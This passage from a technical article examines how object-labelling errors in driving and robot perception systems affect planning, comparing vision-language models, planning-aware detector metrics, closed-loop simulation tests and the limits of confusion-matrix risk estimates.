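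Each model saw pictures of a route with obstacles and had to plan the remaining moves. A run succeeded if it reached the goal without a collision. The researchers also checked whether the model's written output named the right category of obstacle. The totals match the study's results for a drone that flies at a fixed height. The last two columns divide the successes by the number of runs with a right or wrong name:

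| Model | Right action under a wrong name, share of all runs | Success rate when the name was right | Success rate when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idefics3-8B | 40.4% | 59% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 39.7% | 57% | 57% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 37.6% | 68% | 61% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 33.2% | 64% | 61% |
| Molmo2-8B | 24.1% | 33% | 28% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 20.1% | 21% | 26% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 8.5% | 17% | 12% |

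Idefics3's 40.4% is high partly because the model misnamed the obstacle in three quarters of its runs. The last two columns are more informative. Naming the obstacle correctly made a difference of at most 7 percentage points, and Llama did slightly better when it misnamed the obstacle.

Insulation would produce this result, but there are other explanations. A model may produce the name and the moves separately, so that the name never influences the moves. Some routes are also easy. A drone can fly almost straight over a low barrier even if the model misnames the barrier. Hu and colleagues don't count successes under a wrong name as evidence of good reasoning, and they warn that the table doesn't separate causes.

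An engineer could isolate the effect of a label error by changing the label and nothing else, as Man and colleagues did when they relabelled a vehicle in Apollo's internal messages. Replaying recorded drives with "van" changed to "car" would show whether the system's action changes, even if the engineer doesn't know every path the label takes. This test needs a system that passes labels between its parts. It shows which errors matter but not how often they occur, which the engineer can get from the confusion matrix.

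The right grouping also depends on who or what is moving. In Hu and colleagues' scenes, a robot with legs may get past a low barrier that blocks a wheelchair. Engineers would have to repeat the test for each kind of user.

### Scoring detectors by their effect on driving

Running a full simulation for every version of a detector takes time, so researchers have looked for scores that predict how a detector will affect driving. The usual score, mean average precision, measures how well a detector finds and names objects, but not how its output affects what the car does.

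Tanaka, Minoda and colleagues (2025), in *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World*, proposed a planning-aware version. It leaves out hidden objects and penalises a detector for placing an object too far away, since the car might then brake too late. To test it, they moved objects by 0.6 metres in a simulator and measured how well the car drove, on a scale where it scored 0.928 with correct positions:

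| Change in position | Usual score | Planning-aware score | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near objects moved closer | 83.2 | 76.6 | 0.935 |
| Near objects moved away | 83.3 | 24.7 | 0.858 |
| Distant objects moved closer | 77.3 | 79.2 | 0.931 |
| Distant objects moved away | 77.3 | 25.0 | 0.925 |

For objects within 20 metres, the planning-aware score reflected a difference that clearly affected the driving, while the usual score did not. Moving more distant objects away lowered the planning-aware score almost as much, although the car drove nearly as well as before. The planning-aware score therefore gives too much weight to some errors that hardly matter.

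The new score also changed the ranking of real detectors. Of the six that the researchers compared, BEVFusion had the best usual score, at 68.4, but CenterPoint beat it on the planning-aware score by 36.9 to 26.0. These differences have more to do with where the detectors place objects than with how they label them.

*EPSM* (2025) describes a score that also depends on the type of object, because hitting a pedestrian does more harm than hitting a car. Labeling a vulnerable person as something else could therefore count for more than other label errors.

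Kaul and colleagues rated errors by how hard a car would have to brake or steer because of them. Between 65% and 93% of errors fell below their thresholds for a critical error, depending on the system and the kind of error. Not all the errors above the thresholds were dangerous. Because the method ignores lanes, missed cars could be rated critical for braking even when they were outside the car's path, as about 90% of those rated critical on nuScenes were. Kaul and colleagues recommend using the ratings to choose cases for closer study, not to certify a car as safe.

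Testing how label errors affect a whole driving system requires connecting the detector to a planner and letting it drive. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) reports such a test with two planners in simulated 16-second drives. Given the correct objects, PDM-Closed succeeded in 89.7% of drives, but Diffusion Planner succeeded in only 56.8%. Since many of Diffusion Planner's failures were not caused by perception, an engineer has to run the same drives with correct labels and compare the results to measure the effect of label errors.

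### Test data, planners and attackers

All the calculations based on confusion matrices assume that the test images represent what the system will meet. Păsăreanu and colleagues also assume that the mix of images stays the same over time. The split between bright and dark images showed that this is a serious limitation. Test sets can also miss rare errors. TaxiNet never read a left heading as right in 2,101 images, so the model gives that error a probability of zero, but even if the images were independent, the true rate could easily be 1 in 1,000.

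Like Li and Yang's measure of planning-critical errors, the calculations assume that the engineer knows how the planner responds to each output. A Markov chain includes only the paths from label to action that someone has built into it. A chain for the Tempe car that left out the discarded tracking history would have missed one way the car's changing labels did harm.

A confusion matrix counts errors that happened by chance. TaxiNet classified a right heading as left in 10.7% of the relevant images, but someone who altered the markings on a taxiway might cause that error every time. The calculated 21% or 14% would then be irrelevant to the risk.
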